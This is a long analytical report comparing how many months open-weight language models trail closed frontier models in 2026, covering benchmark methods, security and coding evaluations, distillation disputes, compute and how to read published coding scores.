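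The same choice explains a disagreement about an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model of July 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. In the October 2025 edition of Epoch's index, Llama scored 128 and Claude 130. That difference is too small to count under Epoch's rule, but Raschka's method counts any shortfall.

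In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models had been an average of 3.5 months behind since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The headline rounded this to three months. For that estimate, Epoch measured the time between closed and open models at each score instead of on each day. The newer estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval, so the two estimates alone are weak evidence that the gap has grown.

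### Timing each score threshold

Another method measures the time between a closed model first passing a set score on a benchmark and an open model passing the same score, usually at every 5 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, was the first model to pass several of these scores. DeepSeek-R1 passed them on January 20, 2025, so each lag is 130 days, or 4.3 months. Raschka's method gives the same lag for this pair of models.

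The two methods give different lags when an open model passes several marks at once. Suppose closed models first pass 50 percent in January, 55 percent in March and 60 percent in May, and in August an open model that had been stuck below 50 scores 61. Raschka's method uses only the highest level reached, so the lag is three months, from May to August. The threshold method gives lags of seven, five and three months, an average of five. This is how Kimi K2.5 could produce a data point of about ten months without being ten months behind overall, since it had finally passed a mark that closed models had passed long before.

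Measuring a lag also requires choosing which date to assign it to. The 4.3 months could describe the gap in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or in January 2025, when R1 matched it. A forward-looking measure is how long open models will need to match today's best closed model. Buyers often want to know this, but nobody can measure it yet. The lag for Claude Fable 5.2 will be about two months if an open model matches it in January, and about seven if none does until June. Averaging only the gaps that have already closed would leave out the slow ones and make recent lags look too short. A backward-looking measure avoids this by assigning each lag to the date of the open release.

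Around May 2026, a group of analysts used the backward-looking version on 17 benchmarks, which gave them about 110 data points. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not published. A likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests.

The analysts listed a number of problems with their data:

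- Few benchmarks had tested every major model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would probably have passed a mark earlier, and the analysts overruled it in some cases, always to keep a data point it had rejected.
- The first model past a mark has often had a lucky run. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky and may exaggerate the lag.
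- Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and closed models had seen puzzles from the ARC-AGI tests through their paid interfaces. Both could make the lag look longer than it is.
- Many of the older scores came from the developers themselves.
- Faults at inference providers may have lowered some open models' scores, especially on private tests.

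Most of these problems would make the private figure too high. The analysts nevertheless suspected that the lag in real work was even longer, though they called this speculation. They reasoned that closed labs have more business customers to learn from and less need to impress with benchmark scores.

Neither range is specific to coding. The public group included two coding tests, Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench, alongside school mathematics and general knowledge. The private group consisted mostly of unfamiliar puzzles and hard mathematics, with one test of machine-learning code. Part of the difference between the public and private ranges may therefore come from the kinds of task in each group.

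### One model, two to eight months behind

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the frontier range from two to eight months, even though they all measure to its release on April 24, 2026. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb put it 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is the smallest lag he has recorded. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was also about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

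The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much longer lag. CAISI (2026) fixed its list of tests before seeing any results and placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The lag varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024: competition mathematics, public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
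| SWE-Bench Verified: bug fixes in real projects, public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench: rewriting tools in another programming language, private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

A company that looked only at SWE-Bench Verified would think V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench it was 34 points behind.

CAISI combined its results using a simpler formula related to Epoch's. On its scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

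Private tests can't explain the whole difference, because seven of the nine benchmarks in that evaluation were public. The choice of benchmarks also mattered, since V4 Pro did worst on reasoning and agent tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. Faults at inference providers are an unlikely explanation, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

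GLM-5.2 followed a similar pattern in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42 percent, well below Opus 4.6, which had come out more than four months before GLM-5.2.

The estimates differ again on security tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks that take many steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on the short tasks and just under seven on the simulated attacks, though the second estimate is based on fewer tests. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On one simulated attack that might take an expert 20 hours, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which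 was released seven months earlier and was not the leading model in security even then. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found about that lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of security tests.

Averaging over many benchmarks at least keeps a single one from determining the estimate. In June, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the trend in the lag on the Intelligence Index to zero, which gave the date in the paper's title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found that the lag averaged just under five months and had barely changed over time. On December 3, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

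### Release dates, withdrawn models and unreleased ones

The lag is 52 days instead of 64 if it is measured to October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team willing to use Moonshot's own service could measure to that date. In July, AISI took the stricter view and delayed testing Kimi K3 until its weights were public.

The closed model's date can be unclear too. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, but export controls took it off the market from June 12 to July 1, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Ergo's lag at release is 175 days counting from June 9, or 153 days counting from July 1, when customers could use Fable 5 again.

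All these estimates use models that the public could buy at some point. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI gives unreleased models as one reason why its four-month estimate may be too low. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for 60 days before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 124 days behind Anthropic's internal frontier instead of 64. A fair comparison would also use the date when K3.1 Pro was first working inside Moonshot, but outsiders rarely know either internal date.

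CAISI was able to test Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from release. Including it would have moved the coding frontier very little, because it scored 80 percent on PortBench, against 78 for GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy. The gap was larger on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, where Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Unreleased models therefore matter mainly to a company worried about what the most advanced labs, or anyone who steals their models, could do to its software.

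### Four months or eight to twelve

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, has put open models 8 to 12 months behind in coding, while the technology writer Ramez Naam has put them four months behind. Naam's figure matches Epoch's average for general ability, and the lower part of Mollick's range matches the private benchmarks and CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but none of those results is limited to coding.

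The evidence on coding suggests that the open models of mid-2026 lag by more than four months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 still trailed a model more than four months older. Lambert counted 204 days from Opus 4.5 to an open equivalent, and Rašić, after trying Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, thought they matched the closed models of eight or nine months earlier. A lag of twelve months looks too long. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer and stronger than all of these open models. Its 93-day lag on a general index may likewise understate its lag in coding, but an independent private coding test would be needed to measure the difference.

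The table lists the main estimates by date. The Mozilla figure comes from data on how long a task models can finish.

| Date | Source | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek's data, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro on tests CAISI chose in advance | About 8 months |
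| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, daily average since January | 4 months; 6 under the strict rule |
| About May 2026 | Threshold timing | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| About May 2026 | Threshold timing | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, at release | 3.4 months |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
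| June 2026 | Lambert | Personal judgment of when an open model matched Opus 4.5 | 204 days |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 on security tasks | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 on an index of security tests | 6 to 7 months |
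| December 3, 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 93 days; 64 at release |
| December 3, 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo on the Progress Index | 177 days; 175 at release |

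## How the gap has moved since 2023 and why

A company that hopes to switch to an open model next year needs to know whether the lag is shrinking. Analysts who studied much the same models in 2026 disagreed. Some found that open models were catching up faster than before, others that they were falling further behind, and one found almost no change.

### Three eras of catching up

The most optimistic history is *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that no single set of tests can cover the whole period, because developers eventually master each test and people stop paying attention to it. They therefore split the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests. Tests for the early scaling era, from 2022 to 2024, cover school arithmetic, trivia and single-function programming problems. The reasoning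 era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering, and its tests include competition mathematics. The agentic era began with Claude Opus 4.5, and its tests cover software engineering, command-line work and web research.

The researchers ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and settings in use when each open model came out. They set the best result in each era to 100, scored every other model relative to it, and averaged the tests with equal weight. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a composite score of 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, the first open model to come near the frontier, had 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. At the start of the reasoning era, the gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points.

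They then measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and found that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. The table adds a second measure from their data, which is each catch-up time divided by the average interval between frontier releases in that era. The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Days between frontier releases | Releases in that time |
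|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 | 3.7 |

Open models now take far fewer months to match a given closed model, but closed labs also release new models far more often, so open models are still at least as many releases behind as they were in 2023. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The halving of the lag in months therefore helps buyers who need a fixed level of capability, but matters much less to those who have to keep up with the frontier.

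The pattern also depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. GPT-4 was already on sale when Llama 2 came out, so the initial gap in 2023 was wider than 35.8 points. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag in the agentic era is six months, about 30 percent shorter than the reasoning era's 8.5 months rather than half as long. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend.

### Opus 4.5, passed in April or in June

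Cloutier and colleagues count 4.8 months from the release of Opus 4.5 to the first open-weight model to match it, while Lambert counts 6.8. The counts differ only because Cloutier and colleagues stop at Kimi K2.6, which came out in April, and Lambert stops at GLM-5.2, whose weights came out 57 days later.

K2.6 passed on tests and outscored Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, 151.6 to 149.9. GLM-5.1 had matched Opus 4.5 on that index two weeks earlier. Lambert, however, was judging how a model worked inside Claude Code.

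The tests probably also underrate Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the SemiAnalysis suite but was no better to use, which the researchers attribute to Anthropic's superior harness. If Opus 4.5's score is too low, K2.6 reaching that score makes the gap look shorter than it is. GLM-5.2, the model that convinced Lambert, is the open model that reached GPT-5.2's score. For a team that needs the equivalent of Opus 4.5 in daily use, the longer figure is the safer one for planning. More generally, when an open model has matched a closed one only on tests, it seems prudent to allow another month or two before relying on it.

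Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite score, but the SemiAnalysis team still preferred Fable for its daily work.

### Shrinking, growing or flat

An analysis of when models reached set scores on 17 benchmarks points to nearly the opposite conclusion from SemiAnalysis. In its data, which run to about May 2026, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. This pattern appears in both the public and the private benchmarks, which have no tests in common, so a quirk in one test is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports a slight widening, from three months to four, though that change is too small to prove much.

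In June, Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, found two trends in one firm's data. In one, open-weight models' lag behind the frontier had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024 and was heading for zero on December 3. In the other, the average lag across 18 measures stayed flat. The coding index was the main exception among those measures, with its lag falling from 15 months to one or two. On most of the others, the lag grew moderately.

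The forecast did not come true. By Raschka's count, the best open model was still three months behind on the predicted date. He uses a different index from the same firm, but three months is still far from the forecast of no gap. Amazon's release of Ergo two days earlier came closest to fulfilling the forecast, but Ergo was almost six months behind.

*How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, redrew the chart of the shrinking gap using Epoch's index, and the gap no longer fell toward zero. The choice of tests is a likelier reason than the one the post suggests, which is that the original chart ignored how scores bunch up near the ends of a scale. Stretching the scale to correct for that doesn't change which model reached a level first. scaling01 found that agent work and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. In July, Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months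 behind on that index and about 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's, which gives more weight to subjects such as hard mathematics. On Epoch's FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Open models can therefore be catching up on coding tests while falling further behind elsewhere, and an average of the two can stay flat.

Analysts also disagree because they start their trends from different releases. Raschka's lags at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The lag has halved in less than two years if the trend starts from R1, but has barely changed if it starts from Llama 3.1. The 17-benchmark analysis, which ended before the last two Kimi releases, instead puts the smallest lag at R1, because R1 passed several of o1-preview's scores after only 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues count R1 as still 12.1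 points short, and measure the lag up to DeepSeek's update that May.

The gap also moves in jumps, so a study's estimate of it can be out of date within days. On Epoch AI's index, it narrowed and widened again within four days in April 2026. On April 19, GLM-5.1 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best closed model. Kimi K2.6 cut the gap to 6.1 points the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, and the gap returned to 7.8.

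Something similar happened on a larger scale after Kimi K3. The day after Moonshot announced the model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone. When Mozilla took its snapshot on September 1, the gap on Epoch's index was five points, down from an average of eight earlier in the year. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reports that by the end of October an open model was the best buy at only 3 percent of price levels, down from 41 percent in June. Village publishes its own model ratings, and its count ends on October 31, four days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights.

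### Perpetual catch-up

Lambert (2026) described this cycle in February in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. He observed that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. He thought the talk was overblown and put the gap at a steady six months or so. In his account, open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but by then the closed labs have found more valuable tasks that only their models can do. Customers who want those tasks done keep paying the closed labs, which gives the labs the money to repeat the process.

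This fits the evidence better than simple convergence or decline, because it explains how open models could pass Opus 4.5, which had seemed out of reach, without ever taking the lead from closed ones. Lambert thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He expected open models to stay closer in coding, because GitHub has a vast supply of public code and computers can check many answers automatically. Dborin's coding index supports that expectation, though the private PortBench results suggest that part of the progress doesn't carry over to unfamiliar work.

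The theory alone does not explain why the lag is several months rather than weeks or years. The length of the lag depends on how quickly open developers can copy what works, and on how much the closed labs have that open developers can't copy.

### How much open models owe to distillation

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is the most disputed cause. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had generated nearly 29 million more. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese labs, including GLM's developer, Zhipu, and attributed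 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

These figures show how much text the labs collected, but not how much that text improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the American government's accusations that autumn.

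In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert tried to estimate the effect of distillation from the February numbers. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, which he considered too few to matter. MiniMax had over 13 million and Moonshot 3.4 million. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total is 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used 20 billion tokens for the same stage of training. He concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not conclude that it was crucial or that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

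Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives distillation more weight. It estimates that a lab can use distillation to reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, though the evidence is patchy, such as small models that improved greatly after training on R1's outputs. It rates distillation as the most convincing explanation for how labs with few chips keep up.

The two views are compatible if distillation is mainly a way to get started. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that a stronger model's outputs give a new model worked examples to imitate, which helps most when a lab enters a subject where it has none. The lab must then improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Another model's attempts can't replace the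 model's own, and this stage accounts for a growing share of final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert adds that Fable 5 probably came too late to teach either GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights only a week after Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic and the US government are trying to stop this distillation, which could affect the gap in 2027. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that losing access would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have their own data. Two independent labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, have made most of 2026's leading open models, so a successful crackdown could lengthen the best open model's lag for a while even if it barely affected most Chinese labs.

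### Published methods, quick releases and second-hand training data

Open developers also learn from what the frontier labs reveal, and sometimes they only need to know that something can be done. Epoch AI notes that several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, in some cases with several times less computing power. Chinese labs also learn from one another. Lambert describes them as deliberately building on their competitors' published work, while American labs guard their methods, which leak through friendships.

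Copying takes time, however. In Epoch AI's illustration, even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Copying at that speed should keep the lag from growing very long in 2027, but it is hard to get the lag below a few months by copying alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 in 64 days, which leaves little time to study a rival and train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. Moonshot was instead improving its existing K3 model.

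Chinese labs have also been quick to publish. Several told Lambert that they uploaded weights within hours of finishing training, though they have slowed down somewhat now that they have to prepare for more customers. Closed labs wait much longer. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after finishing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Claude Mythos and the release of Fable 5. The closed labs' longer wait makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. It can't explain why catch-up times have fallen since 2023, because the wait was, if anything, longer then. If closed labs test their models for longer in 2027, the lag between public releases will shrink without any improvement in open models.

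Open labs can also get training tasks cheaply by waiting. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with software to run them and a way to check the result. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) reports that leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the labs close behind them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation miss how important these discounted purchases are. A Chinese lab can keep up on almost any test for which someone can build a similar environment.

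### Computing power and withheld models

In the same market, open labs fall behind in new kinds of work because the environments are still expensive or not for sale. Lambert says that the industry's focus shifts every 12 to 18 months, and that in April the closed labs were moving from code into fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where he expects open models to struggle. The effect on ordinary coding in 2027 should be smaller, since the tasks are older and public code is plentiful. It could be larger for software that requires specialist knowledge, such as an accounting system.

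The largest disadvantage is computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was growing fourfold a year.

A rough calculation shows how much of this handicap open labs have overcome. Suppose that ability depended only on computing power and that every lab's computing power grew fourfold a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about 20 months behind, because 4 raised to the power of 20/12 is about 10. If it were four months behind, the leader would have only 1.6 times as much computing power. To be four months behind with a tenth of the computing power, a lab therefore has to use it about six times as effectively as the leader did at the same level of ability. Newer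 methods, copying and distillation together could plausibly account for that difference.

Under the same assumptions, the lag stays constant as long as the ratio does. Epoch AI's essay suggests that both have held steady, but that the ratio will now rise because American companies are building enormous data centers while export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy. If the ratio doubled to 20 and open labs became no more efficient, the four-month lag would grow to ten months. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

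Closed labs also have more users to learn from. Nobody has measured what this is worth in months, but Chinese labs appear to have sought similar data. According to ClawBeat's summary, Anthropic accuses them of buying transcripts of users' conversations from resellers and secretly passing customers' requests to Claude. Developers of open models miss part of this feedback because they cannot see how people use copies running on their own machines.

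Finally, closed labs can keep their best models to themselves. Competitors can't distill models they can't use, and the published lag doesn't count them. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, selected partners got it on April 7, and the public got Fable 5 in June. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index around December 23, eight and a half months after the April date. Moonshot may have done so slightly earlier with K3.1 Pro, released on November 4. That model is well above Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5 is within about a point of Mythos Preview's estimated score on Epoch's. The wait would then be about seven months, compared with K3.1 Pro's official lag of 64 days. This difference will probably persist in 2027, which matters to companies worried about attackers with access to unreleased models.

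### Forecasts for 2027

The forecasts disagree as much as the histories do, and for the same reasons. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01's trend lines show Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group passing American ones late that year, but on Epoch's index the lines never cross. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Z.ai's founder was more optimistic about one fixed target, telling Elon Musk in June that open models would match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable on Raschka's index in November.

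The December 3 forecast failed, which is a good reason to distrust any prediction that open models will catch up by a particular date. Extending a straight line through past lags means assuming that a few lucky releases show a lasting trend, and the closed labs' advantage in computing power will not disappear soon. Open models seem just as unlikely to collapse while several Chinese companies and Amazon are competing to release them. That would probably happen only if the leading developers decided to stop publishing weights, as Meta has at times considered doing.

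Companies planning for 2027 can reasonably assume that open models will lag by three to nine months in coding. Three months was the best open model's lag in early December, and the nine-month figure comes from Lambert. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so a company waiting for an equally good open model can expect one between February and August 2027, or later if it can't use Chinese models.

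## Reading published coding scores

Most companies that consider switching to an open model start from a release announcement. The announcement usually makes a claim like the one in Kimi's launch post, that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got 67 percent, its highest score for any model at the time, according to 字母榜's Chinese-language column *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But on the long engineering jobs in *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), K3.1 Pro scored 13.6 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for Opus 5.5 and 44.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

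A buyer who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the model. Both tests are respectable, and they ask for different things.

### What the main tests ask

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real open-source Python project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, along with the bug report. The agent edits the code, and the evaluator runs tests the agent has not seen. Tests that failed before the real fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. The score is the share of the 500 tasks on which the agent's code meets both conditions. SWE-bench Pro works the same way with larger changes, some of them from companies' private code.

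SWE-bench Verified is nearly saturated, so the best models score too similarly for it to rank them. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that models can score close together on it and much further apart on private tasks. A high score is now only weak evidence that a model is good, though a low score is still a reason to reject it.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task to complete at a command line with limited computing resources, then checks the result with tests written for that task. Moonshot used version 2.1 for Kimi K3 in July and version 4.0 for K3.1 Pro in October, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. Even the top-scoring models fail about a third of the tasks in version 4.0, so it can still distinguish between them.

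DeepSWE and FrontierSWE are newer tests of software engineering, and FrontierSWE's projects are especially long. Neither was saturated in mid-2026. Kimi K3 scored 67.3 on DeepSWE's official leaderboard in July, and in June every other model was well behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE.

Arena's code leaderboards rank models by people's preferences. Voters compare two anonymous models' answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. The site turns these votes into ratings where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, as on CAISI's scale. Small leads mean little. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,542 and GLM-5.1 was rated 1,530, so people should prefer Opus in about 52 out of 100 comparisons. Voters mostly judge what they can see, such as whether a web page looks good and its buttons work, and they don't have to maintain the code.

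### How much one point is worth

Suppose a model solves two-thirds of the tasks on a test. If the test has *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(⅔ × ⅓ / *n*)

which is 4.7 points for 100 tasks and 2.1 points for 500. The true success rate could easily be 9 points higher or lower in the first case, and 4 in the second. Comparing two models task by task and repeating the runs narrows the range, but often not by enough. Cole and colleagues gave every model eight attempts at each of 26 tasks, and Fable 5.2's lead of 10.4 points over GPT-6 Astra still had a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 17.1.

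The test setup adds more uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored three points below Moonshot's figure for Opus 5.5 when Amazon ran the test, and slightly above it when Artificial Analysis did. The two models were probably about level on this test.

A single comparison table can also mix scores from different setups. According to the footnotes in Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3, K3's DeepSWE score came from Moonshot's own Kimi Code harness, GLM-5.2's came from Z.ai's announcement, and the others came from the official leaderboard. K3's official score of 67.3 came from a different harness, mini-SWE-agent, and is better to compare with the leaderboard scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot reported each competitor's best score from any harness.

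Another problem with general indexes is that they cover more than coding. According to Artificial Analysis, the version of the Intelligence Index in use in October combined ten tests, and only two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, are mainly about programming. The others cover subjects such as office work, physics and factual knowledge. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro's deficit grew from three points in October to 11 or 12 by December 4, after stronger closed models had come out and the tests had changed. An announcement from October was therefore out of date within six weeks, although K3.1 Pro itself had not changed.

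### GLM-5.2, test by test

GLM-5.2 has the most varied results of any recent open model. Z.ai's own coding results placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Most of the independent results below come from Mowshowitz. The web development ranking comes from Willison (2026), *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, and the PortBench score comes from CAISI.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2's result in mid-2026 |
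|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Improving a language model through further training | 1st, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 |
| Code Arena WebDev | People's preferences in front-end web development | 2nd, behind Fable 5 |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 3rd, just behind Opus 4.8 and just ahead of GPT-5.5 |
| Vals.ai | A mixture of professional tasks | 5th, behind Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
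| Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | 51, level with GPT-5.4; Fable 5 had 60 |
| LiveBench | A mixture of questions, refreshed regularly | Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |
| Arena's agent leaderboard | Agents' work for real users | 10th |
| JS262 | Writing a JavaScript engine in C, checked by over 90,000 tests | 12th |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning problems | 16th |
| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language; private | 42 percent; Opus 4.6 had 60 |

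Mowshowitz judged GLM-5.2 to be around the level of Opus 4.7 on the traditional benchmarks that a developer might target, close to what Z.ai had announced. It did worse elsewhere, and he wrote that "the less targetable the benchmark, the worse the performance." He suspected that Z.ai had trained the model with benchmarks in mind, though not excessively. He advises treating an open model's scores as a ceiling on how good it is.

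The table only partly supports Mowshowitz. FrontierSWE and PostTrainBench are not benchmarks a developer would obviously optimize for, and GLM-5.2 did very well on both. However, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did oddly badly on PostTrainBench, and he could not explain why. Ranks are also hard to compare across leaderboards. Some list the same closed model several times at different effort settings, so a model in twelfth place may trail only four or five distinct models. PortBench, where GLM-5.2 fell well short of Z.ai's claims, is better evidence because it gives scores instead of ranks and its tasks are private.

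Lambert had seen something similar in April. He presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones because they want to be seen as close behind. Open models were very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. But he also found that they did surprisingly well on plenty of obscure tests, and he thought it would be naive to attribute their success to overfitting. His example of a model with incredible scores but little relevance to agents was Google's Gemini 3, which is closed.

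### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4

K3.1 Pro shows a similar pattern, with a larger drop. OWE-Bench, from the data company Mercor, consists of 26 jobs with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. They include making a database engine faster without breaking it, designing an aircraft, and training a small language model. The agent gets some example cases, and the evaluator grades its work on hidden ones. There is no pass mark. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting material, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. K3.1 Pro's score of 13.6 therefore means that it covered about a seventh of that distance on average, not that it failed 86 percent of the jobs.

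| Model | Type | Average score | Best of eight attempts | Share of time limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 54.6 | 68.3 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 44.2 | 58.3 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 41.6 | 58.4 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 29.1 | 45.6 | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 24.1 | 42.2 | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 13.6 | 20.6 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 12.4 | 23.4 | 56% |
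| GLM-5.3 | Open | 11.8 | 21.0 | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 7.0 | 13.8 | 63% |

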